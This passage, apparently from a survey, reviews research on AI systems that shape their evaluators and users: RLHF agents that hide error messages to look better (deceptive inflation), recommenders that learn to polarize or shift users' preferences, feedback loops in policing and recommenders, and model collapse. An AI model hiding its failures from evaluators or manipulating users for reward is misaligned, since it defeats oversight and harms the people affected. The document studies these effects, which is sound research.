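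A defender of real-time reward could blame the scores in Bob's example. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is that bad, the original Bob should score it lower than −100. At −1,000, influencing him would increase total reward only from the thirteenth step. Carroll and colleagues reply that if the original Bob may lower his score to make sure he wins, the believer may raise his own score in the same way, and the two could keep escalating without end.

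Their stronger argument is a case in which both selves want to be left alone. The original self scores inaction 5 and influence 0, and the influenced self scores them 25 and 20. Over ten steps, inaction scores 50. Influencing the person for nine steps and then stopping scores 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, so the system influences the person even though both selves prefer inaction. Subtracting 20 from both of the influenced self's scores would remove the incentive without changing what that self prefers. A developer can't learn from comparisons between two outcomes whether to subtract it, because they show only differences in score. This offset is harmless when one fixed person does all the judging, but here it determines whether the system has an incentive to influence the person.

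Another objection is that $\theta$ could become part of the state, with one reward function for everything. Carroll and colleagues prove that any of these objectives can be rewritten as an ordinary decision process if the state records the full history. But someone must first choose which $\theta$ evaluates the outcomes. Choosing the current $\theta$, for example, gives the real-time reward objective.

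Carroll and colleagues also argue that no formula of this kind can be right in every case. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She objects beforehand and approves afterwards, with the same scores as Bob. Many people would accept the nudge and reject the conspiracy theories, yet any rule based only on these scores must treat the two cases alike. The argument applies beyond the eight objectives, but it depends on leaving out the information that distinguishes Diana from Bob. Diana might say, while still on the couch, that she would like to become someone who exercises. The model can't directly represent such a wish about one's own preferences, which the paper lists as a limitation. The conclusion is therefore most convincing for broad systems whose developers can't gather this information for every kind of influence. In a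 narrow product, a developer may be able to choose an acceptable objective by hand.

Users can also influence what an algorithm recommends by opening fewer tempting items. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models users who decide sensibly whether to open an item but impulsively how long to stay on it. The algorithm learns how often each type of user engages and recommends whatever will hold them longest. In an invented example, tempting items hold a user for ten minutes on average once opened, and items the user really values hold them for four. If the user always opens the valued items, the algorithm will favor those items only if the user opens fewer than 40 percent of the tempting ones.

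Each refusal gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that users can steer the algorithm only if they look further ahead than a critical horizon; the others end up serving the algorithm's objective. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, shortens the horizon they need. But this only partly solves Bob's problem, because these users' interests stay fixed throughout a session, whereas Bob has no reason to refuse the theories once he believes them.

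### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Bob's preferences change, whereas the user of the simulated booking service is only misinformed. In a DR-MDP, $\theta$ can represent both cases, though Carroll and colleagues think it strange to call a change in belief alone a change in someone's reward function. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by keeping the evaluator's preferences fixed and limiting what the evaluator sees.

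In their model of RLHF, a person compares two runs of an AI agent but sees only observations, such as a log file. The person uses the observations $\vec o$ to form a belief $B(\vec s\mid\vec o)$ about the true sequence of events $\vec s$, and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected value under that belief. The training software wrongly assumes that the person saw everything. If each state always produces the same observation, and comparisons are unlimited, the software learns to score a run by how good it looks to the person. Training directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, leads to the same problem.

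Let $J$ be a policy's true average value, $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value in the evaluator's eyes, and $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ the average amounts by which the evaluator overestimates and underestimates its runs. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}=J+\bar E^+-\bar E^-$$

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with the policy that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy looks better ($J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher) and the evaluator overestimates it more ($\bar E^+$ is higher).
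- *Overjustification*: the evaluator underestimates the policy less ($\bar E^-$ is lower), but its true value $J$ is also lower. The agent has paid too much to make a good impression.

They prove that when RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is, the selected policy must show at least one of these failures. This follows from the equation because the selected policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower $J$ than the optimal one, so it must have a higher $\bar E^+$ or a lower $\bar E^-$.

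One example is an agent that installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The agent can add a command that discards error messages. If the log then contains nothing about CUDA, the user can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose the user thinks the two are equally likely and rates a hidden failure 1 point worse than an open one.

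| What happened | True value | Value in the user's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and CUDA both installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error in the log | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |
| Driver installed, CUDA not attempted | 1 | −2 |

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an agent that logs its errors earns an average reward of 3.5, and the user estimates that reward correctly. An agent that hides its errors earns 3.0 but appears to earn 4.5, so RLHF favors hiding them, a behavior called deceptive inflation. RLHF stops favoring this only when the user thinks a silent log has more than a five-in-six chance of concealing a failure.

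A user's suspicion can also lead RLHF to select a worse policy, an effect called overjustification. Suppose CUDA installs only 10 percent of the time, and the user is 90 percent sure that silence in the log means a hidden failure. The best policy is to install the driver and stop, which has a true value of 1, but the user would judge from the log that it is worth −4.4. Attempting CUDA with the errors showing is worth −2.5, and the user values it correctly. RLHF therefore selects the attempt, which will probably fail, because the user rates it higher than stopping after the driver.

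Lang and colleagues show that even developers who know the evaluator's beliefs exactly may not be able to correct for what the evaluator didn't see. For example, a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent added a command that discards errors. The evaluator's comparisons therefore determine only an average of the two outcomes' values, weighted by the evaluator's beliefs. A reward model could assign a very high value to success with the command and a very low one to success without it, and still fit every comparison. An agent trained on that model would discard errors. More generally, the feedback can't rule out a change to the values if some assignment of rewards to states could produce it and it averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible log.

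Lang and colleagues tested the correction with simulated evaluators in four settings, two based on CUDA and two on a similar task. Ordinary RLHF did not find the truly best policy in any of them, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. In the remaining setting, the CUDA case with even odds, the agent still hid its errors. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback would not determine the best policy in that setting either.

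These tests gave the training software the evaluator's exact beliefs, which no developer has. The model also assumes that people calculate expected values over complete histories. Real people don't, but Lang and colleagues consider the assumption optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. The model covers only concealment, since what the user sees depends on the computer's state and not directly on the agent's actions. An agent that also tells the user how the work went, as the chatbot does in Williams and colleagues' booking service, can mislead the user through what it says, which the theorem doesn't cover.

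## Feedback loops in recommenders and in systems that produce their own training data

In Lang and colleagues' example, the agent hides its errors because hiding them raises its rating. But evaluators and training data can also change when training doesn't reward the change. A recommender that serves only what people currently like still determines what they see, and this may affect what they like later.

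### Interests that run away

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user who has an interest score $\mu$ for every item. When the system shows an item, the user clicks with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$, so a score of 0 gives a 50 percent chance of a click and a score of 1 gives 73 percent. A click adds a fixed amount $\delta$ to the score, and ignoring the item subtracts $\delta$.

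Suppose $\delta$ is 0.01. A reader whose score starts at 1 clicks 73 percent of the time, so the score rises by about 0.005 per showing on average. If the score starts at −1, it falls by the same amount on average. Each step makes the next step in the same direction more likely, so repeated showings of one item can turn mild interest into strong interest and mild dislike into strong dislike.

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interest in an item *degenerate* if its distance from the starting point grows without bound. They prove that two versions of this can occur for an item that the system never stops showing. Interest is *weakly degenerate* if the distance eventually exceeds every limit, even if interest later comes back. This happens if interest can always rise when it is above some score and can always fall when it is below that score. Interest is *strongly degenerate* if the distance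 goes to infinity, so that interest eventually stays beyond any given limit. The strong result also requires steps of limited size and, at extreme scores, an average step that points outward by at least some fixed amount.

The weak condition is very easy to meet. If $\delta$ is negative, because the reader tires of whatever they click, interest keeps returning toward zero, yet a long enough run of luck will one day carry it past any limit. Only strong degeneracy matches the usual worry about runaway tastes. (Jiang and colleagues write that interest in every item of their simulation diverges, but they drew $\delta$ from between −0.01 and 0.01, and the strong condition holds only for the positive half.)

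They then compared five recommenders, each showing five items at a time from a pool of 100 for 5,000 steps.

| Recommender | What it shows | Speed of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | The items with the highest $\delta$ | Fastest |
| Oracle | The items the user likes most now | Second |
| Thompson sampling | Items that score highest in random draws from its estimates of click rates | Third |
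| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Items it has never shown, then those with the highest optimistic estimate | Fourth |
| Random | Any items | Slowest |

The ordinary oracle knows the user's current interests perfectly and optimizes only for the next click, so it has no incentive to change those interests. But it picks the items the user is most likely to click, and each click raises the user's interest in them further. Under every recommender except the random one, the items served and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items.

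When Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to the oracle's rankings, so that some items were shown at random, drift sped up because the user saw items whose appeal grew faster than that of the original favorites. Only larger amounts of noise slowed drift. Adding new items to the pool helped more. If the pool is fixed, the system must keep showing at least one item indefinitely, whereas a steady supply of new items lets it limit how often it shows each one. With five new items per step, drift stopped within 10,000 steps under Thompson sampling, UCB and random choice. Under both oracles, which kept showing their favorites, interests kept drifting at every growth rate tested.

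All of this assumes that clicking increases a user's interest. If interest fades with exposure, the same recommenders produce no runaway feedback loop. Jiang and colleagues say that in their model a recommender can only speed up or slow down a process that comes from the user.

### Logs that misstate what people like

A loop can also distort the record of people's tastes without changing the tastes themselves. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users for whom every item had a fixed value between 0 and 1. Ten new items arrived each round, and each user picked one item, knowing on average 98 percent of its value in advance. Users favored items near the top of the list, multiplying the value they knew about by $n^{-0.8}$, where $n$ is the item's position, so an item in second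 place counted for only 57 percent of its value. A user would therefore pick an item worth 0.6 at the top of the list over an item worth 1.0 just below it. The log records this choice as a preference for the worse item, and the next version of the recommender trains on the log.

Chaney and colleagues tested four common kinds of recommender, which ranked items by popularity, content tags, the choices of a user's social contacts, or hidden dimensions of taste inferred from past choices (matrix factorization). For comparison, they also ran random lists and ideal lists sorted by true value. To measure how alike users became, they paired each user with the one the recommender rated most similar and calculated the pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both had chosen divided by the number either had chosen. Two users with 50 choices each, 20 of them shared, score 20/80, or 0.25. People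 with similar tastes should make some of the same choices, so Chaney and colleagues subtracted the same pair's score under ideal lists.

When the recommenders trained only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. When they retrained every round on all the data so far, all four raised overlap above the ideal level, and the excess grew with each cycle. Randomly matched pairs of users also became more alike, most of all under the popularity ranking. Users who lost more value relative to the ideal lists generally overlapped more with their nearest neighbor. This correlation across simulated users fits the mechanism, in which people with unusual tastes lose most when a system pushes them toward the choices of others. Chaney and colleagues give no overall figure for the loss.

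They also measured how unevenly choices were spread over items, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items are equally popular and approaches 1 if a few items receive all the choices. Matrix factorization and content tags homogenized users' choices to a similar degree, but matrix factorization concentrated them on fewer items, so an audit that tracks only one measure can miss a change in the other. In a preliminary test, weighting the logged choices to correct for the recommender's influence raised the value users received and reduced homogenization.

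*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) simulated a feedback loop starting from a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users of the research site MovieLens. Over 20 rounds, three algorithms recommended films, simulated users accepted some of them, and the accepted films were added to the log of ratings. If recommended films are more popular than the average film in the log by $\theta$, adding $K$ new records to a log of $D$ records raises the log's average popularity by $K\theta/(D+K)$, and the next round starts from that higher average. Under all three algorithms, the recommended films became more popular on average, and fewer distinct films were recommended across all users.

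The mix of genres in users' records also shifted over time, and it shifted more for women, who had supplied about a quarter of the ratings. Their records came to resemble those of the whole population, which consisted mostly of men's ratings. Mansoury and colleagues stress that the change was in the system's representation of taste. Their simulated users chose items by their place in the list and had no underlying tastes that could change. An analyst with only the log might still conclude that women had come to like what men like.

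### The policing urn

A film site records choices among several items, but police officers can discover crimes only where they go. If software sends them where earlier records are densest, it determines which areas will produce new records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of colored balls. Red balls represent past crime records from area A, and black balls represent those from area B. Each day the software draws a ball, sends one officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of the same color.

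If crime is equally common in both areas, the share of red balls settles at a random value. With one ball of each color at the start, every long-run share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The software never detects that the crime rates are equal, however many years of data it collects, because it takes more data from whichever area happened to get ahead.

Suppose an officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11 percent chance in B. Ensign and colleagues prove that the share of visits to B approaches 100 percent. The odds that a new ball is black are 1.1 times the odds already in the urn, because the number of records depends on visits as well as crime. When the urn is evenly split, 52.4 percent of new balls are black, which is B's true share of the crime. But once the urn reaches 52.4 percent black, 54.8 percent of new balls are black, so the share of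 black balls keeps rising past the correct value.

The proof describes the long-run limit, which can take a very long time to approach. If an urn with one ball of each color grew exactly at its average rates, B's share would reach 90 percent only after about 35 billion recorded crimes. With crime rates this close, the starting records and early luck would determine the split over any realistic period.

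Officers shift toward the higher-crime area faster when the difference in crime is larger and the model's memory is shorter. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. They gave each ball in the urn a 1 percent chance of disappearing per round to imitate the limited memory of PredPol, a commercial policing product. Dividing officers in proportion to crime would send 56.7 percent of them to the first area, but over 1,000 simulated days the allocation moved toward sending all of them there. Crimes reported by residents reduce the error because the reports come from both areas wherever officers are sent. If reports and officers' discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the first area a long-run share of about 60 percent.

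To correct for this, the software draws a second ball after an officer finds a crime and keeps the record only if the two balls differ in color. Suppose 90 percent of visits go to A, where the crime rate is 10 percent, and the rest to B, where it is 11 percent. Without the correction, the expected number of new records per day is 0.09 from A and 0.011 from B. With it, the software keeps 10 percent of A's records and 90 percent of B's, leaving 0.009 and 0.0099, which matches the 10 to 11 ratio of the crime rates. Weighting each record in inverse proportion to the chance of a visit serves the same purpose without discarding any records.

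When Ensign and colleagues filtered the records fed to PredPol in this way, without altering the software, its predictions in simulation fluctuated around the correct ratio. The correction accounts for where officers go but not for how much of the crime there they record. If they record a larger share of the offenses in one area than in the other, the corrected system overestimates that area's crime relative to the other's.

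### Stable and optimal predictions

An urn that has turned entirely black sends the officer to B every day, and every new record then agrees with the urn. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general account of predictions that change what they predict. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that appear after someone deploys a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ for the model's error. (Here $\theta$ describes the model, whereas in Carroll and colleagues' work it described the person.) A model $\theta_{PS}$ is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data it brings about:

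$$\theta_{PS}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model $\theta_{PO}$ is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when each candidate faces its own data:

$$\theta_{PO}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

The two can differ even in a simple case. In an example adapted from the paper's coin flip, half of a site's viewers like sports, and the site predicts that they will watch a match with probability $0.5+\theta$. A higher prediction gives the match a better place on the page, so the true probability is $0.7+0.2\theta$. For the other half, the predicted probability is $0.5-\theta$ and the true probability is $0.3-0.2\theta$.

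| Model | $\theta$ | Predicted for sports fans | Actual | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before the site used predictions | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

Retraining on each new batch of data moves $\theta$ from 0.20 to 0.24, then to 0.248, and it converges to 0.25. The optimal model's prediction is off from the viewing rate by almost seven percentage points, but its error is lower than the retrained model's because the exaggerated prediction makes viewers more predictable.

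The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) splits this effect into *learning*, or fitting the data as they are, and *steering*, or moving the data to where errors are smaller. In the example, going from the stable to the optimal model worsens the fit to current data by 0.0069 and gains 0.0111 from the change in viewers. Ordinary retraining does only the learning part. It also raises viewers' chance of watching from 70 to 75 percent, but it doesn't choose a model because of that change.

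Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the error function is suitably smooth and curved. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Similar conditions keep stable and optimal models close together, but they do not always hold. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) contains an example in which the stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a case with an optimal model but no stable one. A system's accuracy is also no evidence that it hasn't influenced people. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to construct predictors that shape outcomes while making predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from those outcomes.

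### Models trained on their own output

Generative models can produce their own training data directly. Imagine fitting a normal distribution to 100 samples, drawing 100 new samples from the fitted distribution, fitting again, and so on. The standard maximum-likelihood fit estimates the variance as the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so with $n$ samples this estimate is too small by a factor of $(n-1)/n$ on average. For $n=100$,

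$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_{100}^2]=0.99^{100}\,\sigma_0^2\approx 0.37\,\sigma_0^2$$

After 100 generations, only about 37 percent of the original variance remains on average. A few runs with unusually high variance raise that average, and in a typical run only about 13 percent remains. The center also shifts by roughly 0.8 of the original standard deviation. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) finds that the standard deviation falls to zero in roughly $n$ generations.

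Language models trained on their own output lose rare words in a similar way. If a word makes up one thousandth of a language and each generation trains on 1,000 words, the word has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the first sample. If it is absent, a model that only reproduces observed frequencies will never produce it again. Suresh and colleagues show that the time until a model forgets a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word appeared in the original text. Rare words disappear because of sampling error, not because any score rewards the model for dropping them.

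If each generation instead trains on all the data so far, including the original 100 samples, the expected variance never falls below about 98 percent of the original, however many generations follow. The second batch is half of the data when it is added, the third batch is a third, and the hundredth is one percent, so each new batch changes the fit less than the one before. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reported that collapse no longer occurred when synthetic data accumulated alongside real data instead of replacing it.

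Some of the later disagreement has been over what "model collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 publications and found eight definitions, including any rise in error, a rise without limit, a loss of all variety, and a loss of rare cases only. In one experiment it discusses, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while the researchers who reported the accumulation result did not, because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic forecasts mostly assume developers delete all earlier data after each generation, which they consider unrealistic, but they take the threat to rare cases seriously.

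Other researchers doubt that accumulating data is enough to prevent collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points to results in which a model trained on accumulated synthetic data ends up worse than one trained only on real data, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulation only delays collapse. The most pessimistic theoretical result is a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that, according to *Context Collapse* (2026), as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This is compatible with the calculation above, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

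By 2026 there was wide agreement that models collapse when they train only on synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls this inevitable, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes mixing in human data, the remedy Lambert mentions, as standard. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes an exception in networks of models that learn from one another, where a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, provided that its sources trace back only to stable data. It remains unclear how much worse a mixture is than the same amount of real data, especially for rare cases.

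### When the human data change too

The remedy depends on people continuing to supply independent data. But people now read and write with the help of language models, so new human text may already reflect earlier models. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that models favor common patterns of language, people absorb these patterns into their own speech and writing, and training later models on the result reinforces the patterns.

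*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) looked for such a loop in people's beliefs. It found sudden and lasting drops in diversity after new GPT versions were released, and presents them as the first real-world evidence of a loop between language models and users that reinforces users' beliefs. The timing fits the hypothesis, but a new release can also change who uses a chatbot and what they use it for, and either change could reduce diversity without altering anyone's beliefs. In the paper's formal model, a community inevitably settles on a false belief if it has both feedback loops and moderate mutual trust. Like Jiang and colleagues' theorems, this result depends on assumptions about how people respond.

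*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who adapt their language to an assistant. In the model, developers choose whether everyone shares one assistant or has a personalized one and, separately, whether the assistant learns from what its users write. If it doesn't, writers can still drift toward the assistant's style, but that style does not change in response.

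### Cutting the loop

One can tell a passive loop from an incentive by checking whether the learner, starting from the same users and data, would act differently if its actions no longer affected future users or data. This is a version of Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for exploited tampering.

Jiang and colleagues' two oracles show the difference. If a user's interests stopped changing today, the ordinary oracle would show the same five items as before, because it considers only what the user likes now. The optimal oracle picks the items whose appeal will grow fastest, even if the user currently likes others better. If interests no longer changed, that choice would get fewer clicks, and a system that maximizes clicks would drop it. The optimal oracle's behavior therefore depends on the feedback loop. Systems that learn such a strategy through reward would have to be tested separately.

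The sports predictions work the same way. Suppose viewers kept their 75 percent chance of watching regardless of what the site predicted. Retraining would leave the stable model at 75 percent, but the best prediction for a site that had been using the optimal model would fall from 83 to 75 percent, because the extra eight points served only to influence whether viewers watched.

Knowing whether a feedback loop involves an incentive to manipulate helps a developer see what kind of remedy could work, but not how much harm the loop does. The ordinary oracle had no such incentive, so removing one would not have helped its users. Ensign and colleagues' correction works on a passive loop because it changes which records reach the learner. In Jiang and colleagues' work, users benefited from a larger supply of new items combined with a recommender that kept exploring them.

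## Experiments with simulated users of recommender systems

Jiang and colleagues programmed their optimal oracle to show the items whose appeal would grow fastest. Other researchers have given a learner only a reward and simulated users, to see whether it learns such a strategy in training. Krueger and colleagues began with environments so small that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these environments unit tests, and a learner fails one if it raises its score by changing its own future inputs.

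### A game against one's past self

In the main test, an agent chooses each round whether to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on its choices in that round and the previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, defecting gives 1/2 more reward than cooperating, but it also puts the agent in the upper row next round, where rewards are 1 lower. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −1/2. With a discount factor $\gamma$, cooperation is the better choice when $\gamma > 1/2$. Krueger and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0, so a properly myopic agent should defect. Despite its name, cooperation is the unwanted behavior here, because it corresponds to a recommender that gives up clicks today to make its users easier to please tomorrow.

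With ordinary myopic training, agents almost always learned to defect. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which tunes training settings automatically. It trains many learners in parallel and, every $T$ steps, replaces the worst-scoring 20 percent with copies of the best-scoring 20 percent. Each learner still gave no weight to future rewards, and selection used only the reward from the last step of each interval. Yet agents in large populations often learned to cooperate.

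This can happen because a single step's reward already includes the effect of the previous step. At the time of selection, an agent that has been cooperating earns 0 and one that has been defecting earns −1/2, so selection keeps the cooperator. Failures were more common with short intervals, which allow more rounds of selection, and with large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent to copy.

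Selection revealed the incentive even when it happened after every step. The paper illustrates this with five agents that do no learning of their own and all start out cooperating, for a reward of 0 each. Agent 1 switches to defection and earns 1/2, so selection replaces agent 2 with a copy of agent 1. In the next round, agent 2 defects for the first time and earns 1/2, while agent 1 defects for the second time and earns −1/2. One round later, both defectors earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0, and selection begins to replace the defectors. If the same rules continue to apply, all five agents are cooperating again by the sixth round.

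Krueger and colleagues suspected two mechanisms, selection over a longer period and the correlation between an agent's current and previous actions. To isolate the first, they replaced population-based training with an outer learner that maximized total reward over the last $T$ steps. Cooperation then appeared only when $T$ was greater than 1.

For the second, they used Q-learning, which here averages the rewards that followed each action. It picks the action with the higher average, except one time in ten, when it picks at random. The agent had no outer loop and gave no weight to future rewards. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defection would average 0 and cooperation −1/2, so the agent would defect. But an agent that usually repeats its previous choice mostly defects after defecting, which earns −1/2, and mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns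 0. It cannot correct for this because it doesn't observe its previous choice. Whenever defection's average rises above cooperation's, the agent defects several times in a row, which lowers defection's average until the agent goes back to cooperating.

In three of the five runs that the paper shows first, the agent went on cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Of all 30 runs, 10 failed, with the averages for cooperation and defection both hovering around −0.07. An average of −0.07 for cooperation means that 7 percent of cooperative choices followed a defection, and the same average for defection means that 43 percent of defections followed cooperation. Over a long run, the agent must switch equally often in each direction, so it cooperates about 86 percent of the time, which is consistent with the 80 to 90 percent in the first runs.

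However, the Q-learning agent failed only when the researchers gave it one artificial memory of a defection that earned −1/2 and began the game as if it had just cooperated. Otherwise it always learned to defect. The failures persisted even in runs of 50,000 steps, so a horizon of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behavior, but this is weak evidence about how often Q-learning would fail in practice.

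In a second unit test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. If it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes all of the first number's variance from the next step. Ordinary training kept the guess for the second number at zero, while population-based training often pushed it upward.

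### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy that rotates $N$ learners through $N$ copies of the environment, so that each learner acts in a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates then passes the benefit to the next learner in that copy, which is one of its competitors in the selection step. In both unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly its level under ordinary training, and no Q-learning agent ended up mostly cooperating. The remedy worked least well with ten learners and selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

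### A news site whose readers change

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader of type $x$ arrives, the recommender puts an article of type $\hat y$ at the top, and the reader clicks on something. The reader type's loyalty $g$ and interest $W$ then change:

$$g_x \leftarrow g_x+\alpha_1 W_{x,\hat y},\qquad W_{x,\hat y}\leftarrow W_{x,\hat y}+\alpha_2$$

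Loyalty determines who visits next. The first rule models departures by making readers who like the top article more likely to return than those who don't. The second models preference shift by always increasing readers' interest in a topic when they see an article on it. After each update, the program rescales the reader type's interests, so a gain in one topic is a relative loss in the others. The researchers set $\alpha_1$ to 0.03 and $\alpha_2$ to 0.003.

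The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. Population-based training used 20 learners and selected for accuracy every ten steps. In 20 pairs of trials with matching random seeds, it made the recommender accurate sooner. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and interests ended up further from where they started. Audiences typically shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps.

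Greater accuracy alone might make a recommender change its readers more, so the researchers also compared drift at equal accuracy. Below 60 percent accuracy, population-based training produced less drift than ordinary training, and above 60 percent it produced more. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. The comparison doesn't fully separate skill from influence, because an audience of one type is easier to predict, so some of the accuracy may come from the drift.

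Context swapping had no significant effect on the speed or size of the drift under population-based training. Without such training, it mainly slowed learning. The researchers think the method is unsuitable for this setting because the copies of the environment diverge. If one copy comes to consist of sports fans and another of politics readers, a learner that moves between them faces a different task at each step. In the unit tests, by contrast, the copies never differed by more than the previous action.

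### Showing people what they dislike

Population-based training of a small click predictor is not how engineers usually build a recommender that plans ahead. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a Q-learner with a long horizon ($\gamma = 0.999$). It made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and received a reward of 1 per click. It could see only how many items from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked. The training population had five users:

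| User | Clicks left-wing | Clicks centrist | Clicks right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Showing left-wing users a right-wing item multiplies their chance of clicking left-wing items by a random factor that averages more than 1. Right-wing users respond to left-wing items in the corresponding way. This rule simplifies a finding from field research that seeing many opposing views often made people more partisan. The chance of clicking is capped at 75 percent, though the formula in the paper's appendix caps it at 100 percent. Recommendations don't change the centrist user.

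Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the trained recommender for 10,000 sessions with each user. With left-wing users, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing items in the first quarter of a session, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing items, although these users rarely clicked them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing items, which the users were now more likely to click than at the start. With right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right reversed. It showed the centrist user items that matched their existing taste, because polarizing content would have reduced clicks without increasing later ones. The same three phases appeared with four kinds of partisan user who were not in the training population.

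The gain from this strategy seems to have been small. Kasirzadeh and Evans found that it earned similar total rewards to a crude recommender that picks sources at random for the first ten items and then uses whichever has the best click rate so far. They take this as a reason for more concern, since training repeatedly converged on the manipulative policy although a nearly equal alternative existed. But the crude recommender also polarized partisan users, if less systematically, because about a third of its random items came from the opposing side.

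Kasirzadeh and Evans don't report a run with the polarization rule switched off, which their definition of exploitation calls for. The result for the centrist user partly makes up for this, because the policy could not polarize that user and behaved differently as a result. Right-wing items had low click rates among left-wing users, so it is hard to explain why the policy showed them in the second quarter except as a way to get more clicks later.

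### Testbeds with changeable users

Both research groups wrote their own simulated users. General-purpose simulators let others build such experiments, and differ in which parts of a user a recommender can change. Google's RecSim draws users from a distribution over visible and hidden traits and models their choices separately. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes RecSim's user model as too simple and its starting distributions as hard to get right without enough data. RecSim's successor, described in *RecSim NG* (2021), lets designers include hidden states such as satisfaction and frustration, and either write the rules for how these states change or estimate parts of the rules from data. *T-RECS* (2021) presents a tool for studying recommenders' effects on society, in which content creators keep adding items. By default, the tool predicts a user's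 score for an item from how well the item's attributes match the user's preferences, but researchers can add richer dynamics.

Newer simulators use a language model to play each user. Agent4Rec, described in *On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (2023), gives its users social traits such as conformity, modeled from real data. Developers check such simulators mainly against real choices. *Mirroring Users* (2025) fine-tunes a model to pick items from a list in the same proportions as real people. In *SimUSER*, Bougie and Watanabe (2025) report closer agreement with humans than earlier simulators achieved, and say that settings chosen with simulated tests increased engagement on a real service. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) compares its simulated users with people's past ratings, recorded shopping sessions and the results of real experiments on food recommendations.

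These checks show whether a simulator predicts what people choose, but not whether it predicts how recommendations change them. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* acknowledges that it does not model lasting changes in users' preferences, and that this matters most when developers use a simulator to optimize systems that influence people over time. A recommender trained against simulated users can exploit any mistake in how they respond, and tests on single choices may miss it.

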